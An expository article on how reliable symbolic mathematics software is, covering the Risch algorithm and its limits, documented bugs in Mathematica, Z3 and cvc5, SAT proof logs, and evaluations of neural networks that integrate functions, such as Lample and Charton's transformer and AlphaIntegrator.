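For $f = e^{x^2}$, no rational function $r$ satisfies $r' + 2xr = 1$. If the denominator of $r$ were zero somewhere, $r'$ would go to infinity there faster than $2xr$, and the two could not cancel. So $r$ has to be a polynomial, but then $2xr$ has a higher degree than $r'$, and the left side can't be the constant $1$. If $f$ is $x\,e^{x^2}$ instead, the equation becomes $r' + 2xr = x$, which has the solution $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the antiderivative is $\tfrac{1}{2} e^{x^2}$.

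Robert Risch turned this kind of reasoning into a general algorithm in 1969 and 1970. Given an elementary function, the algorithm either returns an elementary antiderivative or proves that none exists. Failing to find one with a table of integrals or a student's collection of tricks doesn't prove that none exists.

The guarantee has a condition attached. Consider

$$\int (c + x)\,e^{x^2}\,dx,$$

where $c$ is a constant given by some complicated expression. If $c = 0$, the answer is $\tfrac{1}{2} e^{x^2}$. If $c$ is anything else, no elementary answer exists. The algorithm cannot choose between the two without knowing whether $c$ is zero, and it faces questions like this throughout, whenever it compares coefficients or divides by one. For rational numbers, or for roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, a reliable zero test exists and Risch's algorithm is a true decision procedure.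 For the class of expressions in Richardson's theorem there is no such test, and Richardson showed in the same paper that the question of integration is undecidable there too. Even checking a proposed answer runs into this problem, because it means differentiating the answer, subtracting the original function and finding out whether the result is zero.

### What a designer has to give up

No theorem prover for first-order logic can be sound, complete and certain to halt, because it would then decide validity, which Church and Turing proved no algorithm can do. The same limit applies to solving the Diophantine equations of Hilbert's tenth problem and to any other undecidable question, so anyone designing a program for these problems has to give up soundness, completeness or guaranteed halting.

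A procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and guaranteed termination. Resolution with a fair search is sound and complete but may run forever. A prover that answers "unknown" when it has no more methods to try is sound and always halts, but it misses some theorems. Designers are least willing to give up soundness, though doing so can be useful. For example, a program might evaluate an expression at a hundred random points, find values within rounding error of zero, and report that it equals zero. This test is fast and nearly always right, but it doesn't prove that the expression is zero. Giving up soundness also doesn't guarantee either of the other two properties. Prolog without the occurs check can return false answers and still run forever.

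In practice nearly everyone sets a time limit, which sacrifices completeness. For any limit that a program can compute from the formula, however fast it grows with the formula's length, there are valid formulas that the prover won't prove in time. Otherwise one could run the prover until the limit and conclude that any formula still unproved was invalid, which would again be a decision procedure. Restarting with a higher limit after each failure, as Stickel's prover does with depth, restores completeness, but only if the limit can keep rising forever, and then the program may never halt.

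## Do computer algebra systems and logic solvers keep these guarantees in practice?

A proof that an algorithm is sound applies to a program only if the program implements the algorithm exactly and uses it only where its conditions hold. Computer algebra systems and SMT solvers often fail to meet this standard, sometimes by design and sometimes by mistake. This matters because AI systems often call such programs as tools and may use the output without anyone looking at it.

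### Answers that leave out a condition

A classic error is to simplify $\sqrt{x^2}$ to $x$. At $x = -3$, $\sqrt{x^2}$ is $3$, not $-3$. The two expressions agree only for $x \geq 0$, and the correct simplification over the real numbers is $|x|$. The error may appear much later in a calculation. The area under $\sqrt{x^2}$ between $-1$ and $1$ is $1$, but a program that had already made this replacement would get $0$.

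Solving $ax = b$ as $x = b/a$ is a similar fault. If $a = 0$, the equation has no solution when $b \neq 0$, and every number is a solution when $b = 0$. Anyone who later sets $a = 0$ in $b/a$ at least runs into a division by zero. Cancellation can remove even that warning. Take

$$(a^2 - 1)\,x = a - 1.$$

Dividing by $a^2 - 1$ and cancelling the common factor gives $x = 1/(a+1)$. At $a = 1$ this formula gives $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which satisfies the equation. But the equation becomes $0 = 0$ there, so every other number is also a solution, and the answer is sound but incomplete.

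Mathematicians say that such a formula holds generically, meaning it holds for all parameter values except a few special ones (here $a = 1$ and $a = -1$). The rule that $x^{n+1}/(n+1)$ is an antiderivative of $x^n$ is also generic, since it fails at $n = -1$, where the answer is a logarithm. It makes sense to leave out the exceptions because each division by an expression containing a parameter opens a second case, so ten such divisions can lead to 1,024 cases, most of which the user will never need.

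Complex numbers add another difficulty, because every nonzero complex number has two square roots and infinitely many logarithms, and a program has to pick one of each. No choice varies continuously over the whole plane, so the chosen value jumps across a line called a branch cut, usually the negative real axis. Familiar rules then fail for some inputs. The rule $\sqrt{zw} = \sqrt{z}\,\sqrt{w}$ fails for $z = w = -1$, where the left side is $1$ and the right side is $i \cdot i = -1$.

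Jumps can spoil real integrals as well. An antiderivative of $1/(2 + \cos x)$ is

$$F(x) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \arctan\!\left(\frac{\tan(x/2)}{\sqrt{3}}\right),$$

and differentiating $F$ confirms it. To integrate from $0$ to $2\pi$, a careless program would compute $F(2\pi) - F(0) = 0$. That cannot be right, because the integrand is never less than $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The tangent goes to infinity at $x = \pi$ and returns from minus infinity, so $F$ drops there by $2\pi/\sqrt{3}$. Adding the drop back gives the true value, about $3.63$. The Risch algorithm and similar methods give no warning of this, because they work on the formula and not on its graph.

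Some of these omissions are conventions rather than bugs. If the manual states that a command solves equations generically, then $b/a$ correctly answers a narrower question. The omission becomes a bug if the program still returns $b/a$ after the user has declared that $a = 0$. The distinction doesn't help a language model that receives only the text "b/a". *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) describes a more general problem, the lack of a formal specification of when output is guaranteed to be correct. Without one, users who found that two computer algebra systems disagreed had to run both on many random inputs to learn which was wrong.

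### Wrong determinants in Mathematica

In *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013; published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014), Durán, Pérez and Varona describe an error that no convention can explain. They had a conjecture that certain determinants are always positive and were searching for a negative one. They used only whole numbers to avoid rounding errors.

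One of the three mathematicians found apparent counterexamples with Mathematica, but another checked them with Maple and found that they were not counterexamples. Mathematica then produced false counterexamples to a theorem that Karlin and Szegő had published in 1961, and it returned different results for the same input.

To isolate the fault, they filled a 14-by-14 matrix with random integers between $-99$ and $99$, multiplied its columns by powers of ten from $10^{123}$ to $10^{1412}$, and added a random integer of at most three digits to each entry. Mathematica calculated the determinant of one such matrix twice and gave two values:

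$$-3.26 \times 10^{9768} \quad \text{and} \quad -8.16 \times 10^{9768}.$$

Maple and Sage both gave about $1.95 \times 10^{9762}$, so Mathematica's values had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large. It is easy to check which is right by comparing the leading digits with those of the determinant of the original matrix of one- and two-digit numbers. They must match because the powers of ten multiply to $10^{9733}$ and the small numbers added at the end barely change the result.

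The error affected versions 8 (2010) to 9.0.1, then the current version, but apparently not versions 6 and 7. When the bug was reported in October 2013, Wolfram Research, which makes Mathematica, acknowledged what appeared to be "a serious mistake" and passed the report to its developers. Durán and colleagues add that the company had replied similarly to earlier reports of other bugs but had not fixed them in the next releases. They also complain that outsiders cannot inspect the program's source code or see a list of its known bugs.

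A second system exposed the error here. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) suggests relying more on results that two independently developed systems confirm. That is sensible, but two systems can share an error, as tests of SMT solvers have shown.

### How many bugs do SMT solvers have?

Researchers look for bugs in solvers by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Crashes are easy to spot, but the tester has to know the right answer to recognize a wrong one. Winterer, Zhang and Su addressed this problem in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020) by combining two formulas with known answers into a new formula whose answer follows from the construction.

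Start with two formulas that both have solutions:

$$x > 0 \land x > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y < 0 \land y < 1.$$

Introduce a new variable $z$, meant to stand for $x + y$. Then $x$ equals $z - y$ and $y$ equals $z - x$, so one can replace some occurrences of $x$ and $y$ accordingly:

$$x > 0 \,\land\, z - y > 1 \,\land\, z - x < 0 \,\land\, y < 1.$$

Any solutions of the original formulas give a solution of the new one. For example, $x = 2$ and $y = -1$ give $z = 1$, and all four conditions hold, so a solver that returns "unsat" is wrong. If neither formula has a solution, the method joins them with "or" and adds the condition $z = x + y$, because otherwise $z$ could take a value that makes the new formula true.

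Between July and October 2019, Winterer and colleagues generated about 800 million such tests from 75,097 starting formulas and ran them on Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. They reported 57 bugs, and the developers confirmed 45, including 29 soundness bugs (24 in Z3 and 5 in CVC4). Eight of the Z3 soundness bugs were about three years old. Mixing the starting formulas' variables was important, as only 5 of 50 reported bugs reappeared when the researchers joined the formulas without doing so.

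Agreement between programs does not prove that their answer is correct. In one of the tests, both solvers returned "sat" for a formula about text strings that has no solution, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

Later campaigns raised the total sharply. Winterer (2024), in *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*, counts 1,825 bugs reported in Z3 and CVC4/cvc5 over the five years to July 2024. Of these, 483 were soundness bugs, of which developers had fixed 349. Some very short formulas expose such bugs. Winterer and Su (2024) found a soundness bug in cvc5 with the single condition $\tan(\sin(\sin a)) > a$ on an integer $a$. The left side is never below $-1.2$, so $a = -2$ satisfies it.

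More recent counts are lower, and the mix of bugs is different. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas. It reported 45 bugs: 35 crashes, 6 cases where the solver correctly returned "sat" but gave values that don't satisfy the formula, and 4 wrong verdicts. A crash returns no answer, so it reduces coverage but doesn't affect soundness. In the latest campaign, *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reported 20 bugs in Z3 and 20 in cvc5 over six months. Developers confirmed 18 of the Z3 bugs and 19 of the cvc5 bugs.

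These counts show that new code keeps bringing new errors. Most of the bugs that Sun and colleagues found were only in the development versions. A draft bug report from March 2026, Z3's *[nseq] Soundness bug* (2026), lists four problems without solutions for which a new string solver on a development branch returned "sat", while the existing solver correctly returned "unsat". The counts don't measure the solvers' precision on ordinary problems, because fuzzers deliberately produce strange formulas and the number of bugs found depends on how long and how cleverly people search.

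Both wrong verdicts count as soundness bugs, but a wrong "sat" is much easier to catch, because anyone can test the values that come with it. Maltsis and Winterer give an example in which Z3 returned "sat" for an equation that requires two whole numbers with the product $6.95232$. No whole numbers have that product, so the values Z3 supplied did not satisfy the equation. A wrong "unsat" comes with no values to test, and it is more harmful when the solver is used to prove theorems, because users then take it as a proof.

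Solvers also fall short of completeness in practice. Winterer describes a separate tool that searches for incompleteness bugs, in which a solver fails to settle a formula that it should be able to handle. The tool found 31, and developers have fixed 20.

### A misplaced check in cvc5

In 2026, a wrong "unsat" came to light in cvc5's reasoning about finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number $p$. Zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, use equations over these fields, and in this case $p$ had 77 digits. Some of these programs protect large sums in cryptocurrency, so developers verify them formally. The verifier uses the solver to search for values that satisfy the program's equations but violate a required property. If the solver returns "unsat", meaning that no such values exist, the verifier reports that the property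 holds, so a wrong "unsat" could lead developers to trust a faulty program.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains the fault. The solver looks for sums of the form $b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + \cdots$, which programs use to write a number in binary. If each of the $n$ variables is $0$ or $1$, the sum is at most $2^n - 1$, so a sum of $2^n$ or more is a contradiction and the solver may return "unsat". But the code tested the size of the sum before checking that the variables were limited to $0$ and $1$.

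A single equation was therefore enough to produce a wrong answer:

$$2a + b = 4.$$

The solver treated the left side as a two-digit binary number, which must be less than $2^2 = 4$, and so returned "unsat". But $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and $a = 0$, $b = 4$ are both solutions. The rule was correct, but the code applied it without checking its condition, like a program that divides by $a$ without checking that $a \neq 0$.

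Suppose a program contains this equation and its designers want a guarantee that $a$ is always $2$. The values $a = 0$, $b = 4$ violate this requirement, but the faulty solver could return "unsat" when searching for a violation, and the verifier would then declare the program safe. A single such equation could make the verdict on an entire program wrong. According to TBTL, at least two verifiers use this part of cvc5: the open-source version of Picus and TBTL's own tool, NAVe. TBTL found the bug while testing NAVe and does not name any flawed program that passed verification. The fix moved six lines of code, and the cvc5 developers accepted it on 27 February 2026.

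### Proof logs for SAT solvers

Fuzzing finds bugs but cannot show that none remain. A proof log lets a separate program check each answer, so users don't have to trust the solver. The method works best for SAT solvers, which handle formulas built only from true-or-false variables and the words "and", "or" and "not". When a SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can write out the steps it took to reach that result.

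Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates such a log with the same four clauses that unit resolution could not refute earlier:

$$(1)\ P \lor Q \quad (2)\ P \lor \neg Q \quad (3)\ \neg P \lor Q \quad (4)\ \neg P \lor \neg Q.$$

In the LRAT format, the complete log has two lines. The number 1 stands for $P$, and a 0 marks the end of a list:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which consists of $P$ alone, and lists clauses 1 and 2 as the reason. To check it, the checker temporarily assumes that $P$ is false. Clause 1 then requires $Q$ to be true, which makes both parts of clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so $P$ must be true. The temporary assumption provides the single literal that unit resolution lacked. The second line adds the empty clause from clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes $P$ true, and clause 3 then makes $Q$ true, so clause 4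 is false.

The older DRAT format lists only the new clauses, so a checker has to search for the earlier clauses that produce each contradiction. LRAT lists those earlier clauses in order, which makes the log longer but the checker so much simpler that people have proved checkers correct. A separate tool can convert DRAT to LRAT, and nobody has to trust the converter, because the checker rejects any step that the listed clauses don't justify. Both formats also allow steps that delete old clauses to save memory, and steps that add a clause that doesn't follow from the others but can't make a solvable problem unsolvable.

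The logs can be large because a hard problem may take millions of steps. Philipp tested 206 of them, which took up 21 gigabytes in total, and the largest was 4.6 gigabytes. Checking need not be slow, though. On the larger logs, his verified checker was about as fast as the best unverified one, and on eight processor threads it needed 0.38 of the time. An older verified checker, cake_lpr, took about eight times as long, but its correctness proof extends down to the machine code. (All of these times come from one laptop that was also doing other work.)

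The checker must also be reliable, and some widely used ones are not. Philipp found that drat-trim, a standard tool for checking DRAT logs, reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it read $-010$ as $-8$ instead of $-10$. Given a formula that required letter 8 to be true and letter 10 to be false, it derived a contradiction about letter 8 and accepted a "proof" that the formula had no solution.

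### Why other programs are harder to check

SMT solvers contain a SAT solver, but they also use facts about numbers, strings and other data. A log must include steps that justify these facts too, with a different kind of step for each kind of fact. Linear inequalities have short certificates. Given $x \geq 2$, $y \geq 2$ and $x + y \leq 3$, adding the first two gives $x + y \geq 4$, which contradicts the third, so the log only needs to include how many times to add each inequality. Polynomial equations can also have certificates, in the form of multipliers that combine the equations into $1 = 0$. No multipliers can do this for $2a + b = 4$, because any combination would still be true at $a = 2$, $b = 0$. A sound checker would therefore have rejected any such certificate for cvc5's wrong answer.

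The solver also rewrites the problem before it starts, introduces new symbols and replaces "for all" statements with particular cases. Each of these operations needs a justification. Steps that add clauses which do not follow from the others are safe for SAT but unsound once the letters stand for facts about numbers, so Philipp excludes them from his SMT format.

His results show that broad coverage is possible in a limited setting. AI agents extended Z3 to write certificates and wrote two verified checkers for those certificates. He tested the system on Verus, which verifies Rust programs by sending queries to Z3. The checkers, with a separate verified method for 16 queries, confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus relied on in 20 packages of code. This took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus's own work. But the test packages included the code for which the agents had designed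 the certificate format, and the format does not cover queries about strings and some other kinds of data.

A valid proof can also be about the wrong problem. A new SMT solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, so it solved a problem that still contained them. It returned "unsat" with a correct proof, which a verified checker accepted. Philipp concludes that the checker itself has to read the original problem and confirm that the proof starts from it.

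For computer algebra, only some answers have easy certificates. To check that

$$x^4 + 4 = (x^2 + 2x + 2)(x^2 - 2x + 2),$$

one multiplies out the right side. That the two factors do not split further over the real numbers takes a separate argument (both have negative discriminants). An antiderivative is harder to check, because that can require the general test for zero that Richardson's theorem rules out.

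Checking a computer algebra system's answer also requires first deciding what must be proved. SAT solvers avoid this difficulty because a clause has one fixed meaning, so everyone agrees on what a proof must establish. Before a checker could accept $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ or $x = b/a$, someone would have to specify which numbers $x$ and $a$ may be, which square root the symbol means, and whether the answer must cover the exceptional cases.

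## How reliable are neural networks that output solutions directly?

Computer algebra systems and SMT solvers apply rules that people have proved correct, and they give wrong answers when the code implements a rule incorrectly or applies it where its conditions don't hold. A neural network that writes out a solution has no such rules. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its output resembles a large collection of solved examples, and no theorem links those numbers to whether the next answer is correct. The only way to measure the network's reliability is to test it on problems and count the correct answers.

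### What a test score can establish

Without a proof, a tester can measure only precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) in place of soundness, and coverage (the share of solvable problems that the system gets right) in place of completeness. A network can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose a test contains 1,000 integrals, of which only 100 have an elementary antiderivative, and a network answers all 1,000 and gets 98 of the 100 right. Its coverage is 98 per cent, but its precision is 9.8 per cent because the other 902 answers are wrong. If the tester leaves out the 900 unsolvable integrals, the same network's precision rises to 98 per cent.

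Even an error-free test leaves room for errors. Let $p$ be a system's true error rate on problems from some source. If the tester draws $n$ problems independently from that source, the chance of seeing no error is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5 per cent when

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. If the true error rate were higher, the test would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one error. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is at most about $3/n$. After 5,000 problems without an error, the bound is 0.06 per cent, which still allows 600 wrong answers in a million. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million error-free problems.

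The bound holds only for problems from the same source, because $p$ is an average over that source. Suppose one problem in 10,000 is of a certain type and the system gets all of these wrong. A test of 5,000 problems has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. The system can then score 100 per cent on the test and still give a wrong answer to every user who needs to solve a problem of that type.

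### Integration as translation

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a network to integrate functions much as other networks translate between languages. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026), Lample and Charton were the first to do symbolic calculation directly with a transformer, the type of network that language models are built on.

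A transformer reads and writes sequences of symbols, so a formula has to become a sequence. Lample and Charton first treat it as a tree, with operators at the branching points and numbers or variables at the ends. They then write each operator before its branches, which turns $2 + 3 \times (5 + 2)$ into

$$+ \;\; 2 \;\; \times \;\; 3 \;\; + \;\; 5 \;\; 2.$$

Each operator takes a fixed number of branches, so only one tree fits the sequence and brackets are unnecessary. Integration then amounts to translating one sequence into another.

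Training required tens of millions of integrals with their answers, which Lample and Charton produced in three ways:

- Forward generation gives random functions to SymPy and keeps those it can integrate (20 million pairs).
- Backward generation takes a random function $F$ and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and $F$ the answer (40 million pairs).
- Generation by parts takes random functions $F$ and $G$ with derivatives $f$ and $g$. If the collection already contains the integral of $fG$, the formula $\int Fg = FG - \int fG$ gives a new pair (20 million).

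Each method has a bias. Forward generation finds only integrals that SymPy can already do. Backward generation can go beyond SymPy, since differentiation always works, but it tends to produce long problems with short answers. It would almost never produce $x^3 \sin x$, whose antiderivative contains 15 operators. Integration by parts generates some of the problems that backward generation misses.

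For differential equations, Lample and Charton also work backwards from the solution. Starting from $y = x \ln(c/x)$, they solve for the constant to get $c = x e^{y/x}$, then differentiate to eliminate $c$. The result simplifies to $xy' - y + x = 0$.

The network writes an answer one symbol at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next symbol. The simplest method always takes the most likely symbol. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial answers, for example ten, extends each of them, and again keeps the best ten, so it ends with ten complete candidates. For integrals, SymPy then differentiates each candidate and compares the result with the original function. For differential equations, it substitutes the candidate into the equation, because a correct answer can look different from the stored one. For example, $xc - x \ln x$ also solves $xy' - y + x = 0$, with a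 different meaning for $c$.

Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if at least one candidate passed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each 5,000-problem test set by networks whose training data included the same kind of problem.

| Test problems | Average length of problem and answer (symbols) | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals, forward | 19 and 50 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
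| Integrals, backward | 70 and 21 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Integrals, by parts | 18 and 26 | 96.8 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| First-order differential equations | 124 and 23 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| Second-order differential equations | 149 and 24 | 43.0 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Every test problem had a solution and the network always produced an output, so the one-candidate column gives both precision and coverage on these problems. The other columns measure only coverage, because a list of fifty candidates can contain forty-nine wrong answers, and SymPy, not the network, picks out the correct one. Without this check, more than half of the answers for second-order equations would be wrong.

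Lample and Charton compared the network with commercial software on 500 backward-generated integrals. Mathematica solved 84.0 per cent with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, while Maple solved 67.4 per cent and Matlab 65.2 per cent. The network, giving one answer per problem, solved 98.4 per cent, usually in less than a second each. On first-order differential equations, the network solved 81.2 per cent with one candidate and 97.0 per cent with fifty, compared with 77.2 per cent for Mathematica. On second-order equations, Mathematica solved 61.6 per cent, more than the network did with one candidate (40.8 per cent) but less than it did with fifty (81.0 per cent).

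The time limit hardly affected the integration result. With three minutes per problem Mathematica solved 84.6 per cent, and it would have reached only 86.2 per cent if every problem still running at that point had ended in success. One integral that it missed was

$$\int \frac{16x^3 - 42x^2 + 2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8 + 112x^7 - 204x^6 + 28x^5 - x^4 + 1}}\,dx = \arcsin(4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2).$$

The expression under the root equals $1 - (4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2)^2$, and Mathematica solved the integral once Lample and Charton had rewritten it that way. The network found the answer from the expanded form. A network trained only on forward data, that is, on integrals SymPy had solved, could even do some that SymPy could not, such as

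$$\int \left(x^2(\tan^2 x + 1) + 2x\tan x + 1\right) dx = x^2 \tan x + x.$$

The scores fell sharply when the test problems came from another generator. The network trained on forward data solved at most 17.2 per cent of the backward problems, even with fifty candidate solutions. The one trained on backward data solved 27.5 per cent of the forward problems and failed on functions as simple as $x^5 \sin x$. Lample and Charton explain that a network trained on backward data learns that integration shortens formulas, which is false for forward problems. A network trained on all three kinds of data solved 94.3 per cent of the forward problems, but the high scores still apply only to problems from these three generators.

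### Was the comparison with Mathematica fair?

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica greatly overstated. His main objection is to the choice of problems. All 500 test integrals came from backward generation, because a computer algebra system had by definition already solved the forward ones. Differentiation usually makes a formula much longer. In Davis's example, $\sin(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))$ applies the sine four times, but its derivative is a product of four factors containing ten sines and cosines in all.

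The comparison therefore tested very long formulas with much shorter antiderivatives. Davis understands why Mathematica's developers had not prioritized such problems, and he doubts that any application produces many of them. He also suspects that the network may rely on incidental patterns in the generator's output. For example, a differentiation program usually writes the factors of a derivative in a fixed order, and nobody had tested the network on the same factors in a different order.

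Davis also points out that Mathematica had to search a larger space. Many integrals and differential equations have solutions that need special functions, such as Bessel functions, and Mathematica searches for these too. The network was limited to elementary functions, and every test problem had an elementary solution. Its formulas also contained only one variable and whole numbers from $-5$ to $5$, so Davis was sure it could not integrate $1/(x^2 + a^2)$, a standard textbook problem.

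Roger Germundsson, head of research and development at Wolfram, made a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks*. He called the training data "a thin slice of possible expressions" and noted that the comparison used only two of Mathematica's many solving functions. The Facebook group replied that very simple modifications would let a future version handle special functions. Davis partly agrees, at least for integrals, but expects that adding special functions would greatly enlarge the search when solving differential equations.

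Another objection is about simplification. The integral

$$\int \left(\sin^2(e^{e^x}) + \cos^2(e^{e^x})\right) dx$$

looks forbidding, but the function is identically $1$, so the answer is $x$. None of the three generators was likely to produce such a problem. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify the function before integrating and so could not have solved it. Davis considers this easy to repair by calling a simplifier first, although the system would then depend even more on conventional software.

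The most important objection about precision is that the network always gives an answer. Most complicated elementary functions have no elementary antiderivative, and even a small change to a function that has one usually produces a function that doesn't, as with $(c + x)\,e^{x^2}$ earlier. Davis argues that on random complicated functions the network would almost always be wrong, while Mathematica would stop without an answer or run out of time. Lample and Charton's test could not reveal this difference, because it included no unsolvable problems and counted wrong answers the same as missing ones.

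Later work also raised doubts about the overlap between training and test problems. Shafiq and colleagues report an analysis in which up to 74 per cent of the test expressions were very similar to training expressions, differing only in a constant or a sign. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) questions whether a test set split off from such data can be independent of the training data at all. Lample and Charton had argued that the network could not have memorised the problem space, since it saw about $4 \times 10^7$ examples out of some $10^{34}$ possible expressions. But a network that cannot memorise every problem can still do well on near-copies of problems it has seen.

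Another comparison suggests that such results depend heavily on the test set. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) combined eight networks and kept whichever answer passed the differentiation check. The combination solved 99.79 per cent of its test problems, but Mathematica solved 98.30 per cent of the same problems, far above its 84.0 per cent in the earlier comparison. Lample and Charton did show that a network can find antiderivatives that good software misses, but the size of their network's lead over Mathematica depended mostly on the 500 problems used in the test.

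### Failures next to solved problems

Davis supported his doubts only with arguments, but Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the network itself in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, using the version trained on all three kinds of data. They multiplied very simple functions by random whole numbers from 1 to 100. Numbers in this range were common in training, making up 99.4 per cent of the positive whole numbers in a sample of the training data. The table shows the network's failure rates in per cent.

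| Function | Likeliest answer wrong | No correct answer in 10 | No correct answer in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 \ln(k_2 x)$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $k_1 x$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $k_1 x^{42}$ | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| $k_1 e^{k_2 x}$ | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| $k_1 \sin(k_2 x)$ | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| $k_1 \cos(k_2 x)$ | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| $k_1 \tan(k_2 x)$ | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |

A calculus student would integrate every function of the form $kx^{42}$ by the same rule, raising the exponent to 43 and dividing by 43. The network integrated $26x^{42}$ correctly as $\tfrac{26}{43}x^{43}$, but for $88x^{42}$ its most likely answer was $8x^{43}$. For $53x^{42}$ it wrote $(x^{44} + x)/x$, which equals $x^{43} + 1$ and has the derivative $43x^{42}$.

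The pattern of failures suggests that the network had not reliably learned to do harder divisions. To integrate $k_1 \ln(k_2 x)$, it only has to copy the two numbers into the template $k_1 x(\ln(k_2 x) - 1)$, and integrating $k_1 x$ only requires dividing by 2. The other functions require dividing by 43 or dividing one coefficient by another.

Welleck and colleagues also took ordinary validation problems that the network had solved and changed each one slightly. When they multiplied the function to be integrated by a whole number, the network's most likely answer was wrong in 16.3 per cent of cases. When they added $e^x$ instead, it was wrong in 3.3 per cent. These errors are striking because the new antiderivative is just the old one multiplied by the same number, or with $e^x$ added.

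The network failed much more often on sums of problems it could solve separately. It could integrate $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ individually, but for $x^{209} + x^{764}$ it wrote $\tfrac{1}{205}x^{205}$, losing one term and getting the other wrong. For sums of two powers it had integrated correctly one at a time, its most likely answer was wrong in 84.9 per cent of cases, and none of fifty candidates was correct in 70.8 per cent. When allowed one candidate, it failed on 79.2 per cent of sums of four validation problems it had already solved.

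To find failures automatically, the researchers wrote a program that repeatedly alters problems and keeps those that the network gets wrong. It found that the network could integrate $2x^{42} + 21$ but not $2x^{42} + 22$. It even found failures on constant functions, such as $-136$, for which the network's answer simplified to $-128x$.

The network's probabilities were not a useful guide to whether its answers were correct. In an experiment on simple functions, the network produced 500 candidate answers per problem. Even when none of them was correct, it gave the most likely one an average probability of 0.94. When a correct answer did appear, it was often near the bottom of the list with a tiny probability. Keeping only the answers with high probability would not have improved precision much.

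Generating more candidate solutions per problem lets a network solve more problems, but the candidates take longer to check. For functions of the form $k_1 e^{k_2 x}$, increasing the number of candidates from one to 500 cut the failure rate from about 30 to 3 per cent. For 3,000 sums of powers, SymPy took about five minutes to check one candidate per problem and more than two hours to check fifty.

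The network could score above 95 per cent on held-out problems and still fail often on functions of the form $kx^{42}$ because the held-out problems came from the same generators as the training data. In a space of $10^{34}$ expressions, such functions hardly ever come up, so a random test contains few or none of them, and failures on them barely affect the average. The training data also contained too few examples of each type to force the network to learn the general rule, so it could fit the data with a narrower one.

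### Networks that choose the next step

A different design takes the arithmetic away from the network. In *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024), the network doesn't write the antiderivative. It picks a part of the current formula, a rule to apply to it, and any details the rule needs, and a conventional program then carries out the step. For

$$\int \cos(x + \tan 2 + e)\,dx$$

the network might propose the substitution $y = x + \tan 2 + e$. The program makes the substitution and returns $\int \cos y\,dy$, for which the network then proposes the rule for the cosine. If a proposed rule doesn't apply, the program leaves the formula as it was. The search tries the likeliest steps first, backtracks when it returns to a formula it has already explored, and succeeds when no integral sign remains.

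This changes the soundness question. A network that writes the whole answer can put a false formula in front of the user with a single wrong symbol. A network that only chooses steps can waste time or reach a dead end, but if every rule is correct, every finished answer is too. Soundness then depends on the rule program, which someone can inspect rule by rule, and no longer on the network's millions of learned numbers. (It can still go wrong in the ways that computer algebra systems do. A power rule without an exception for $1/x$, for example, would make the whole system unsound. AlphaIntegrator has a separate rule for that case.)

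Ünsal and colleagues trained AlphaIntegrator's network on 42.5 million steps from SymPy's step-by-step integrator. On 10,000 unseen problems, AlphaIntegrator solved 87.3 per cent and SymPy's integrator 83.3 per cent, although SymPy had 120 seconds per problem and AlphaIntegrator only 10. AlphaIntegrator explored an average of 12.9 formulas for each success, compared with 25.6 for SymPy. SymPy's integrator missed some ordinary problems, such as $\int x\cosh x\,dx$, which needs a single integration by parts.

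AlphaIntegrator also did well on the simple functions that the older network had failed on. With five candidates per step, it failed on 0.4 per cent of the functions $k_1 x^{42}$ and on none of the functions $k_1\cos(k_2 x)$. It still failed on 6.2 per cent of the exponentials and 14.1 per cent of the tangents. The comparison with the older network is inexact, because Ünsal and colleagues give the range of coefficients as 1 to 50, but their figures for the older network are identical to those that Welleck and colleagues published for 1 to 100. The improvement for sines and cosines is probably too large to be explained by a difference in range, and it makes sense that a program that divides exactly would remove errors in division.

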